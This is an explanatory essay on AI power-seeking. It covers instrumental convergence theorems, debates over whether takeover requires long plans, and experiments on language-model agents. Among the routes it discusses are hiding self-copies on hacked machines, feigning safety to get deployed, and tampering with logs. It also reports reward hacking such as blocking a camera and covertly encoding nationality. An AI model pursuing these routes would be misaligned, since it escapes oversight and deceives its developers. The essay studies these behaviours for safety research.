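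Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham, which combines a person's chances of achieving each goal on a list. They prove that a high score on the second measure guarantees some empowerment, but that empowerment can be very large even when the person can achieve none of the goals. In simulated random environments the two measures were correlated, but the same state scored highest on both only about half the time.

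Another disagreement is about what the agent knows. A lottery player has little power to win, even though buying the right ticket would do it. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of their measure that uses the policies an agent can actually find instead of the best ones. In their example, one branch leads to two rooms that are easy to find. The other leads to one easy room and two more that the agent can enter only by finding two particular actions among an astronomical number. With uniform random rewards, the difficult branch has a power of 3/4 for an ideal agent but only 1/2 for one that knows just the easy room. The easy branch has a power of 2/3 for both, so the difficult branch gives more power only to the ideal agent.

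### From useful to pursued

The theorems are formal versions of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, serve very many different goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that discussions of the thesis often run three claims together:

- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
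- They are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim needs more support than the one before. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and far fewer want to rule the world. A result about staying switched on or keeping options open is therefore weak evidence of how much power an agent will seek. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

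His objection to the theorems themselves concerns the shuffling. Suppose a designer replaced the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If the network were big enough, most shuffles would favour entering it. If defenders of the theorems accept this, the danger has an easy remedy. If they reply that a sensible agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same, it's unclear why counting states was informative.

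The same thing happens in the lobby. If someone divided room A into a hundred alcoves, most shuffles would favour room A's side, although nothing important had changed. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on counting states, but not for the simpler argument that an agent never loses by gaining an option.

Thorstad adds that shuffles don't describe how agents acquire their goals. A man who prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her would rob her if the values he assigns to the two acts were swapped, but this doesn't make him a likely robber. His upbringing didn't assign those values at random, and training doesn't assign an AI system's values at random either. Thorstad argues that systems trained on a large part of human writing understand what people want well enough to avoid crudely misreading their instructions. Turner had anticipated a version of this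 argument in his thesis, and replied that a system may know exactly what people wanted without acting on it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited form of the thesis. Instead of using the reward-per-step model, he compares positions by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. In his basic sense, one position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other does, and more. An agent that maximises expected utility, and whose goals we know nothing about, is then more likely to choose the more powerful position than the other. If the extra range extends in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the more powerful position.

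Gallow has called results of this kind uninteresting, because they follow almost directly from the definition of power. Tarsney replies that they also imply that an agent would be willing to give something up to gain power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 in its current position and 0.9 in a more powerful one, but would get 0 if it tried to move and failed. It would accept up to a 44 per cent risk of failure.

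However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict such choices without knowledge of the agent's goals. His proof compares two powers over ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the rest equally likely.

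| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with every outcome but one | 1 | 0.92 |
| Happy with only one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is choosing can't rank the powers in a way that predicts the choice.

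The instrumental convergence thesis is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Almost every agent in Tarsney's model would want this power, unless its prospects were already very good or it had to give up too much in the attempt. If AI agents operate in a world of many competing parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, the thesis may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

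Tarsney accepts part of Thorstad's objection, since he doesn't claim that the goals of real systems resemble random ones. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, in a group of friends so deferential that any of them could choose the pizza, everyone has absolute power over the toppings. But he thinks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

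Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show how much power an agent will seek, and Tarsney's results show that some options are attractive under almost any goal. Neither point settles what a particular value estimate rewards, which depends on how the agent acquired the estimate.

### Two ways an estimate can favour power

An estimate may reward options directly. Empowerment does this by design, but a value estimate can also do it when an agent learns its goal late. Suppose the agent doesn't learn which rewards apply until it has left the lobby. Room A is then worth 1/2 per step on average and the hall nearly 2/3 if the agent is patient, so an accurate value estimate is almost the same as Turner and colleagues' measure of power. The agent chooses the hall every time, not just for two-thirds of goals, and it is right to do so because it doesn't yet know which room it will want. Turner's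 thesis describes a similar task, in which a person tells an AI system its objective only after it has begun to act.

An agent that already knew its goal would be wrong to use this estimate. If room A had the highest reward, the agent would give up that reward to keep options it didn't need. If the agent scored positions by power alone and could wait in the lobby, it would stay there, because the lobby has the most power. The agent with the doubling stock did much the same when it valued leftover stock and never consumed any.

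An estimate trained on a single goal gives options a high value only where they have served that goal. If the reward is always in room B, the agent learns that the hall is better than room A. If the reward had always been in room A, it would have learned to enter that room and let the door lock behind it, so choosing the hall doesn't show a general preference for open options. The estimate rises with power only where the route to the goal passes through powerful positions. Cicero's network, for example, valued supply centres because they decide the score in Diplomacy.

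The distinction can fail when the agent meets a new situation. Suppose it scores places by their number of exits, a feature that matched the reward in every building where it trained. In a building where the goal is in a room with one door, it will still go to the hall, which has more exits. Thorstad describes a real case from research by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He points out that this was a very simple system and expects broader training to make such errors rarer. Keys are also much narrower than power in general, and the agent valued them only because they had been useful in its training.

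To tell the two kinds of estimate apart, one can offer the agent an option that is useless for its known goal. An estimate that rewards options directly will rise, and the agent may give up some reward to get the option, while an accurate estimate for a single goal will not change. If a single-goal estimate rises anyway, the agent has probably learned to value something that used to accompany success, and varying the option should show what that is.

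## Whether taking power requires a long plan

An agent whose value estimate favours money, access or open options may move towards power without planning to take it. The power theorems, and Thorstad's objections to them, concern whether agents would seek power. A separate argument holds that most agents could not get very much of it:

1. Gaining great power takes many coordinated steps.
2. Only an agent that finds the whole sequence beforehand will carry it out.
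3. Agents with limited computing power cannot find such a sequence.

If all three premises are true, no agent with limited computing power will gain great power. But people have limited computing power, and some have founded empires or dominated industries. So at least one premise must be false for people, and it may also be false for AI systems.

### How many steps does it take?

The premise that gaining great power takes many steps seems the most likely to be true. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) lists steps that taking over the world might involve, such as founding many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

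The number of steps an agent needs to reach a strong position depends on where it starts. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that few people devote themselves to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Similarly, an AI system that already controls a company's servers and bank accounts may be only a few steps from a very strong position, because other people have already built most of what it needs.

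### Does long-range strategy give AI an advantage?

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at many skills, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that it will gain much from long-range strategy. They compare a firm run entirely by AI with one whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers. The human-led firm can use AI for any task whose results someone can check fairly soon, such as designing a bridge or writing a program. The AI-run firm therefore has an advantage only if AI is also much better at setting strategy over many years.

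Barak and Edelman's main reason for doubt is that the world is chaotic. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. Beyond some range, no model does better than a rule of thumb. They expect forecasts in business and politics to have the same limit.

Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above, yet the chief executives earned three times as much. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. This evidence is weak because companies also choose leaders for experience and charisma, which lowers the average test score even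 if intelligence helps, and because we can infer little about a system far outside the human range from differences among people.

Long tasks are also hard to train on, because the risk of a dead end adds up and an agent rewarded only at the end seldom receives any reward to learn from. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train many powerful systems on short-term objectives, and they doubt that such training would produce long-term goals.

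The language model GPT-3, for example, was rewarded in training for predicting the next word, or part of a word, in text that people had written. If GPT-3 were optimizing to make its own output as predictable as possible over a long passage, it could write "blah" again and again. It would score badly on the first few words and then very well, because each further "blah" would be easy to predict. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training never rewarded it for accepting a loss on one word to gain on later ones.

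Barak and Edelman conclude only that an AI system with long-term goals would have no overwhelming advantage over people using short-term AI. They do not defend the three-premise argument as a whole, and their conclusion leaves open how far an agent could get without a long-range strategy.

### Growth, short plans and tampering

Critics of the essay replied that the chaos argument suits systems that stay within fixed bounds, such as the weather. Wealth and technology have grown for a long time and are not close to any limit, so there may be plenty of room for better long-term planning. Defenders can answer that such growth has a predictable part, which a simple rule captures, and an unpredictable part, which no planner can exploit.

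An agent may not need a long forecast to benefit from growth. An investor whose capital grows by 10 per cent a year on average will have, on average, about 117 times as much after fifty years. The investor only has to keep reinvesting, without predicting which years will be good. Likewise, the agent with the doubling stock made the right investment at every step by searching three steps ahead.

Another reply accepts that long-range strategy offers little advantage and concludes that a very capable AI would use simple, short plans instead. For example, it might break into computer networks, hide copies of itself on as many machines as possible, and then design new technology that lets it do without people. Even this plan has several stages, each with many steps, so it does little to show that taking power needs few steps. It is a better argument against the premise that an agent must find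 the whole sequence beforehand. The hidden copies would be useful whatever the AI did next, so it could make them before working out the rest.

A comment under Barak and Edelman's essay adds that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so they would have to show that every such strategy fails. That is true, but the AI would also have to recognise the working strategy among many that only look promising.

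Another objection is that systems with short-term goals may develop longer-term ones. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for how well the software seems to work in the first hour. The AI may learn to hide faults by altering logs or faking user reports. When the company discovers this a month later, it adds these cases to the training data as examples of behavior to avoid. The AI might learn not to tamper at all, or it might learn to avoid only tampering that would be discovered within a month. In the second case, the correction has extended the horizon of its goals from an hour to a month.

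Selection could have the same effect. In a group of 100 systems, 5 might have long-term goals and hide their tampering well, while the other 95 have short-term goals and tamper carelessly. If each round of checks eliminates half of the careless systems and none of the careful ones, the share with long-term goals rises from 5 to 63 per cent after five rounds.

The objection assumes that companies keep correcting faults this way despite the danger. They might not, because the tampering also harms their own business. But each correction would make the visible problem disappear, which could persuade them that it had worked. Developers may also be able to avoid the problem by using a training method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose. The system optimises only over the short term, but its reward includes an overseer's judgement of whether an action is good for the long term. In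 three experimental settings, this method could prevent multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning caused, even when the overseer could not detect the cheating.

### A route that rises and a route that falls

An agent can sometimes reach a distant goal without finding the whole sequence of steps beforehand. Huberman's chess program forced checkmates far beyond the range of its searches, because those searches could always find a better position, its opponent could not undo its progress, and it avoided dead ends. It is not known how many routes to power meet those conditions.

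Suppose twenty ferry routes connect a group of islands, and a company owns one of them. Each season it can take over one more, which immediately adds 1 to its profit per season, after costs. The company looks one season ahead and does whatever earns the most in that season. It takes over a second route because 2 is more than 1, then a third because 3 is more than 2. After 19 seasons it owns all twenty, and nobody can ship goods between the islands without its consent. It first considers owning all twenty in the last of those seasons.

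In another group of islands, no rival will sell. A company there earns 5 per season. It could build a deep-water port that would attract all the cargo and raise its profit to 20 per season, but building takes four seasons, and the company would earn only 1 in each. The table shows what the company does if it adds up only the profits within its search.

| Seasons searched | Total profit without the port | Total profit if it starts building now | Decision |
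|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | Does not build |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | Does not build |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | Does not build |
| 6 | 30 | 44 | Builds |

Getting the port requires a much longer search than getting the ferry monopoly, even though the port takes four steps and the monopoly takes nineteen. The temporary fall in profit on the way to the port stops the company, while the number of steps makes no difference if every step pays for itself.

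A better value estimate would remove the obstacle. A company that looks one season ahead will start building if it scores a quarter-built port more than 4 points above no port, because the higher score outweighs the lost profit. It will finish if its scores rise by similar amounts at each later stage. Whether a short search can follow a route therefore depends on both the route and the agent's value estimate.

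Luck can also get an agent past a fall. Suppose the company starts building by mistake in one season out of a hundred. If it searches five seasons ahead, one mistake is enough, because with three seasons of work left, finishing the port would yield 3 + 20 + 20 = 43, compared with 25 for giving up. On average, this happens within about a hundred seasons. A company that looks one season ahead would stop work immediately, so it would need four mistakes in a row to finish the port, and the chance of that is one in 100 million. If unfinished work did not decay, four separate mistakes would be enough, which would take about 400 seasons.

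### When foresight is hard to replace

The best defence of the premise is that most routes to great power are more like the port than the ferries. Barak and Edelman, for example, describe an AI chief executive with a strategy in which no single step makes progress on any measure the board can check. The benefits come only if the firm follows the strategy to the end, as when a chess program sacrifices its queen for a distant win. An agent with a short search and an ordinary value estimate would never begin such a strategy.

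But if the world is as unpredictable as Barak and Edelman believe, such strategies are risky for everyone. If some event had a 20 per cent chance each season of making the port worthless, only 41 per cent of ports would open before that happened. The more chaotic the world is, the less a short-search agent loses by ignoring routes that worsen its position for a long time before improving it.

Some preparation also has to be secret, and secrecy takes effort now but helps only later. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that tries to appear safe so that people will deploy it. Such an effort makes more sense for a system with long-term goals than for one that needs results soon. However, an agent without a long plan also has less to hide. The ferry company's takeovers look like ordinary business, and an investigator who read all its internal documents would find no plan for a monopoly, so people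 would have to notice the growing number of routes.

The islanders might then respond by banning further takeovers once the company owned twelve routes. A company that looked only one season ahead would trigger the ban by buying its twelfth route, while one with more foresight might stop at eleven until it had won political support. Huberman's program faced an easier opponent, a lone king. Barak and Edelman also expect people to defend themselves with short-term AI, for example by making computer systems harder to hack.

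Opponents who can respond at every step also make fixed plans less useful. Opposition therefore strengthens the premise that agents cannot find a complete route but weakens the premise that only agents with one will succeed. When opponents are active, agents that succeed have probably replanned along the way.

The remaining difficulty is that an agent may have formed its value estimate without any experience of positions of great power. A ferry company that has owned between one and five routes can reasonably assume that the sixth will be as profitable as the fifth, but it may be wrong about the thirteenth if owning so many makes enemies. A neural network's scores for positions unlike those in its training may be just as unreliable. This objection is weaker when the same few things, such as money or access, remain useful at every level of power.

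These points support the narrower premise that an agent needs foresight when a route worsens its position for longer than it can search ahead and its value estimate doesn't make up for this. It also needs foresight when early steps provoke a response that it can't later overcome.

### Can a limited agent find a long plan?

With good intermediate goals, even a small computer can find a long plan. The premise that limited agents cannot find a long sequence is plausible if they have to examine every possibility. But suppose the visitor to the unfamiliar city, who chooses among three roads at each of forty junctions, knows ten landmarks along the way, one every four junctions. The visitor can then plan each stretch separately, examining 81 sequences per stretch, or 810 in all.

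An agent can also start with an outline and fill in the steps later. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay gives an example from mathematics. Richard Hamilton outlined a possible proof of the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but it was not obvious that the outline would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The commenter argues that scientists and engineers depend on long-range programmes as much as chief executives do. Hamilton's programme was a long plan, but it lacked the complete sequence of steps that an agent needs according to the argument.

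An agent may also get its plan from someone else. Huberman's program got much of its ladder from chess books, and an AI system might find a route to power in its training data or in a user's instructions. The limits on its own search would then matter much less.

### Does Carlsmith require a long search?

Carlsmith's 2021 report is about AI systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world good enough to show what gaining power would do for them. His definition of planning does not require long-term objectives or a complete plan. He counts AlphaZero as planning, along with MuZero, a related program that learns its own model of a game, although both plan again before every move.

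His later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out what an AI system would need in order to make a rational attempt to take over the world:

- It can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out, and this process drives its behaviour in the case at hand.
- Its later behaviour is consistent enough for it to carry out the plan it has chosen, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't.
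- Its search includes a plan for taking over.
- It cares about causing some outcome in the world.
- It has an *adequate temporal horizon*, meaning that it cares about consequences far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and for the resulting power to be useful.
- Its overall incentives favour the attempt.

The adequate temporal horizon is about the range of concern, meaning how far ahead an agent cares about outcomes. In Carlsmith's example, an assistant that has to fetch coffee within five minutes has no reason to take over the world if doing so would take longer. Even if it could search years ahead, nothing it found beyond the five minutes would help with the coffee. Carlsmith's 2025 restatement also separates concern from planning, listing the time horizon under the system's motivation and the range of plans it considers under its agency.

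Two of Carlsmith's other conditions do concern search. The system has to consider a plan for taking over and then carry it out. The ferry company becomes powerful without doing either, because it doesn't consider a monopoly until the last takeover and it makes a new plan every season. This doesn't contradict Carlsmith, who is describing deliberate attempts to take power. He also recognises that an AI might begin by seeking a little more freedom or a few more resources, as many people do, although he expects takeover would become a direct aim at some point.

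The difference matters for the condition on incentives. Carlsmith imagines an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of success. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money if she has to live in hiding, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. An agent on a rising route may never face such a choice. The ferry company risks little with any one takeover, so fear of failure would not deter it as it might the employee.

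Carlsmith thinks AI systems will meet most of these conditions by default, because people want assistants that can run a company or carry out a week of programming. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short, and about incentives. In his view, traditional arguments for expecting AI takeover rely heavily on assuming that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways.

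### Long-term power as a side effect

The ferry company cares about only a single season, yet it ends up with a monopoly that could last for decades. Commenters on *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers*, a forum post about deceptive AI, discussed the same possibility. The post defines a "behavioral schemer" as an AI that eventually takes substantial action intended to gain long-term power over its developers. One reader objected that this definition would cover almost any AI that caused a catastrophe, because almost every such catastrophe involves an AI gaining lasting power.

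The post's author replied that the definition depends on intention, so it excludes an AI that gains long-term power without aiming for it. The reader then cited a story in which AI systems stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere with them, which looked like a deliberate attempt to gain lasting power. The author thought it more likely that these systems had short-term goals, such as surviving for the moment. To tell the difference, the author suggested that a system with only short-term goals would not arrange to have power in ten years if the arrangement gave it none before then. The reader agreed that seeking short-term power for short-term goals can produce long-term power as a side effect, but was unsure how often the distinction would be useful.

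The test in effect offers the system a route that brings no gain for ten years. A system that accepts must care about what happens afterwards, or must have learned to value such arrangements for their own sake. A system that refuses may still become very powerful if each short-term gain leaves it better placed for the next.

Carlsmith gives a related reason not to rely on short-term goals for safety. A system that cares only about its reward within one training episode (a single attempt at a task) will plausibly try to seize control of the process that assigns the reward if that would get it more reward before the episode ends. In his 2021 report, he thinks short-term goals would probably help, but warns that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

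Power gained as a side effect may be easy to lose. Carlsmith expects systems with short-term goals to be more willing to give up power once they have finished with it. The ferry company would sell all twenty routes for 21, because it would earn only 20 from them in the coming season. A one-season range of concern was enough to gain the monopoly, but not to keep it. The sale might not make the islanders any safer, however, because the buyer could have longer-term aims.

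### What would count against each position

The positions in this debate reject different premises, and some reject none of them.

| Position | Premise it rejects | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A capable agent may be only a few steps from great power | Great power takes many coordinated steps | Even well-placed agents need long chains of steps that depend on one another |
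| Short-term gains can add up to great power | Only an agent that finds the whole sequence beforehand will carry it out | Short-search agents stall or lose their gains even when every step pays for itself |
| Growth leaves room for better long-range planning | Limited agents cannot find the sequence | Over long periods, elaborate strategies do no better than simple rules such as reinvesting |
| Capable planners will consider routes to power by default (Carlsmith) | Limited agents cannot find the sequence | Capable planners regularly overlook routes to power that would serve their goals |
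| Long-range strategy gives AI little advantage (Barak and Edelman) | None | Firms run by AI consistently beat firms with human leaders and the same short-term AI |
| Correcting late-discovered tampering creates long-term goals | None | Corrected systems also behave well under later checks that played no part in their training |

An experiment could test the premise that an agent must find the whole sequence beforehand by varying the number of steps to a strong position separately from the length of any temporary loss on the way. If agents that replan failed more often on longer routes, even when every step was safe and profitable, the premise would gain support. If the number of steps made little difference and the agents failed mainly when a loss lasted more steps than they could search ahead, the premise would be true only of routes with a temporary loss.

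## Evidence from language-model agents

Researchers have tested parts of this premise on language-model agents by varying how far ahead the agents plan and how often they replan. Most of these experiments involve games, errands or question answering, where little power is at stake.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to a program that carries out some of the text as actions, such as a web search or a move in a game. The agent observes its situation, writes some reasoning, chooses an action and observes the result. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version of such an agent as a policy that chooses each action based on the user's request and the record of earlier actions and results.

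Like a receding-horizon controller, this agent commits to one action and then decides again with new information. A controller discards the unused part of its plan, but a language agent's written plan usually stays in its *context*, the text the model reads before each action. The old plan can therefore influence later choices, either keeping the agent on course or continuing to mislead it.

A receding-horizon controller scores positions with an explicit formula, but most language agents have no such formula, so their value estimate is implicit in the network and can be inferred only from their choices. Their search horizon also varies, since a model may write about one future step or twenty.

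Some developers give their agents a predictive model of the environment. The agent in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) uses one to compare several candidate actions before it acts. The design borrows from a form of model predictive control that samples many possible sequences of actions and favours those predicted to best meet its objective.

### How often to replan

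In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often an agent planned in Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. The agent was Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, without extra training. The table shows averages over 100 games for three of the schedules, with text measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| When the agent wrote a new plan | Share of maximum score | Tokens written |
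|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

The agents' scores differed by less than one achievement per game, but constant replanning used the most computation and barely improved the score. In a second task, the agent had to find a target in a partly hidden network of points. The agent that replanned at every step backtracked most and succeeded less often than agents that planned less frequently. Paglieri and colleagues think this happened because it kept changing its plan.

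They then trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, to decide for itself when to plan. It did well, scoring 0.387 and writing only 1,714 tokens, even though it finished few of its plans. According to a second model that judged its play, it completed 20 per cent of them within 15 steps and dropped another 41 per cent for good reasons, such as the arrival of a monster.

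Otani and colleagues compared two agents on about 3,000 questions that require database queries or Wikipedia searches. One wrote a complete plan and replanned only when a step failed, while the other chose one step at a time. The table gives examples of their accuracy.

| Model and question set | Full plan, replanning on failure | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, KQA Pro | 90.1% | 91.2% |
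| GPT-5-mini, GrailQA | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, GrailQA | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 51.7% | 61.5% |

Agents that planned one step at a time were neither consistently more nor less accurate than agents that wrote full plans, but they usually had to read two to three times as much text. They also got stuck more often. When searches were unreliable, Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call in 67 per cent of HotpotQA tasks when planning one step at a time, compared with 14 per cent when writing full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan prompts a model to change its strategy instead of repeating itself.

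These tasks suit a full plan because the databases don't change and a failed query does no harm. Otani and colleagues expect that planning one step at a time may still be better for exploration or in highly uncertain environments.

An agent that plans far ahead must make assumptions about what it hasn't seen. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents look for a coin in a nine-room building without a map. Cautious agents relied only on the connections they had observed. Bold agents guessed the rest of the map, planned all the way to the coin and replanned when a move failed, much like a certainty-equivalent controller.

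The bold and cautious agents succeeded about equally often. Without hints about the map, the bold agents attempted many more impossible moves and saved little computation. When given statistical hints, for example that one room is west of another 83 per cent of the time, the bold agents called the model about 40 per cent less often than the cautious agents. Some of that reduction may come from the hints, which the cautious agents never received.

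The bold agents that wrote their assumptions down as a formal map treated these hints almost as facts. If a route depends on four independent hints, each right 83 per cent of the time, the whole route is right only 47 per cent of the time. In this building, a wrong guess led to one failed move. Where a wrong move leads to a dead end, relying on hints this heavily would cause the kind of failure that FF-Replan had with flat tyres.

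### Does step-by-step reasoning fail on long tasks?

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that reason one step at a time fail to plan because they take whichever action looks best at the moment. The agents in the study answered questions by following links through networks of facts. Every network contained a route to the answer, and the researchers identified as traps the links that scored well at first but led to poor results.

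The study compared four methods. The single-step agent took the link with the best immediate score. Beam search kept several partial routes but also ranked them by immediate scores. A third agent simulated a short way ahead before choosing. The fourth, FLARE, is a receding-horizon planner. By default, it simulates routes three steps deep, uses a language model to score them, takes one step and searches again.

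| Method | Average step at which the agent first went wrong | Share that then recovered | Share that took a trap at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1.6 | 5% | 56% |
| Beam search | 2.0 | 11% | 72% |
| Short lookahead | 2.8 | 22% | 24% |
| FLARE | 3.2 | 30% | 18% |

The methods did about equally well when the researchers forced every agent to start with a correct step, and all the agents failed when forced into a trap. This is good evidence that the first choice caused most of the difference between the methods.

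Wang and colleagues also prove that a single-step agent can do arbitrarily badly. For any score that prefers one action to another, they construct a world in which the preferred action earns nothing and the other leads to a large reward. But this shows only that a misleading score can lead to bad choices, because an agent that knows the exact long-term value of each action needs to look only one step ahead. The argument applies to language models only if their implicit estimates leave out later consequences. Wang and colleagues assume this when they define reasoning as choosing actions by local scores.

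The FLARE paper's results suggest that training can supply much of the missing foresight. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, an ordinary prompted agent succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. FLARE raised this to 77.8 per cent, but an agent that had learned from rewards and reasoned before acting reached 77.4 per cent without FLARE's search. A tree search that committed to its whole plan reached 73.5 per cent. This favours replanning, although FLARE also differs from that tree search in other ways.

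Otani and colleagues' one-step agents did about as well as full planners on some of the same question sets. They could see that a query had failed and retry up to eight times, which made early mistakes easier to correct. Choosing one step at a time therefore fails on long tasks where the first step looks better than it is and the agent can't recover from it, rather than on all long tasks.

### Measuring power in text games and on websites

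In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games in which an agent pursues goals by choosing from a menu of actions. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains that MACHIAVELLI defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world and counts it from four sources: physical energy, money, effects on other people's well-being, and social influence. The power score is the sum of these effects over a playthrough, averaged across playthroughs. If each effect counts as 1, a playthrough in which the agent gains money in three scenes and social influence in two has a total of 5.

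Some of the agents learned from reward and chose actions without looking ahead. According to Park and colleagues, reward-trained agents without ethical safeguards were the best at achieving their goals and also behaved unethically most often. These agents relied on learned preferences instead of a plan. However, the games' writers had supplied the stories and menus, so an agent could gain power by following an existing storyline one choice at a time. The power score can't distinguish an agent that valued power itself from one that gained it only in the course of pursuing a reward.

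Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured empowerment, the influence of an agent's actions on its later states, without scoring success at any goal. They measured the influence an agent actually exerts, not the most it could exert. They trained networks to match each situation with what the agent observed a random number of steps later, once with the agent's action as an input and once without it. The more the action improves the matching, the higher the estimated empowerment.

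In two simple puzzles, the estimates of empowerment agreed well with exact calculations. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason in writing, empowerment in one puzzle fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. On WebArena, a set of imitation websites, empowerment rose with task performance in three areas but not in the fourth, online shopping, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices.

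High empowerment estimates were sometimes misleading. Qwen2.5-32B left the imitation discussion site for real websites in 40 per cent of its attempts there, which raised its estimate even though it did badly at the task. In a customer-service test, the smallest models had the highest estimates because they made many kinds of invalid request and got many different error messages.

In the most relevant test, set in a modified shopping site, GPT-4o had to find login details and use them before it could begin its assigned task. It did so in 137 of 182 attempts and received no reward for the login itself. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when it entered valid details and −0.094 bits when it entered invalid ones. This approximation can be negative, although true empowerment can't.

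In this case, the agent responded to an obstacle in a way the task required. The successful version of GPT-4o could see only its previous response, so it could carry a longer plan forward only by rewriting it at each step. A version without that memory failed to log in. The researchers measured a rise in empowerment, but this doesn't show that the model valued access for its own sake.

### Training on one step with an overseer's approval

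If agents learn long-range strategies from delayed rewards, a developer might try to remove those rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this with Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA adjusts it only according to

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want.

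Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this rule an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current action, for example by making a bad action look good. They also compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

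In the second, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for some applicants than for others. It scored higher than any honest method could. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

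In the third experiment, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, and the task ended when a camera detected a box going in. An agent trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

The loan experiment also shows how a two-step strategy can arise without a plan for it. During ordinary training, the model first learned a trick that needed little coordination between the summary and the decision, and only later learned a better one that needed more. The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, since the model behaved much the same when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them.

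### Does approval bring long-range value back?

The overseer's approval acts as a value estimate because it takes the place of γV(s′) in the Bellman equation. In the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from the value function of a well-behaved policy. An agent trained on one step can therefore act on consequences many steps away, provided that the overseer foresees them. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer training horizon to do the task well. This is the usual trade-off, in which a less accurate value estimate requires more search.

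MONA changes the source of the estimate, which must be the overseer's prediction rather than what happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested an alternative that resembles policy rollout. They let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and used the result as approval. The cheating returned, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy.

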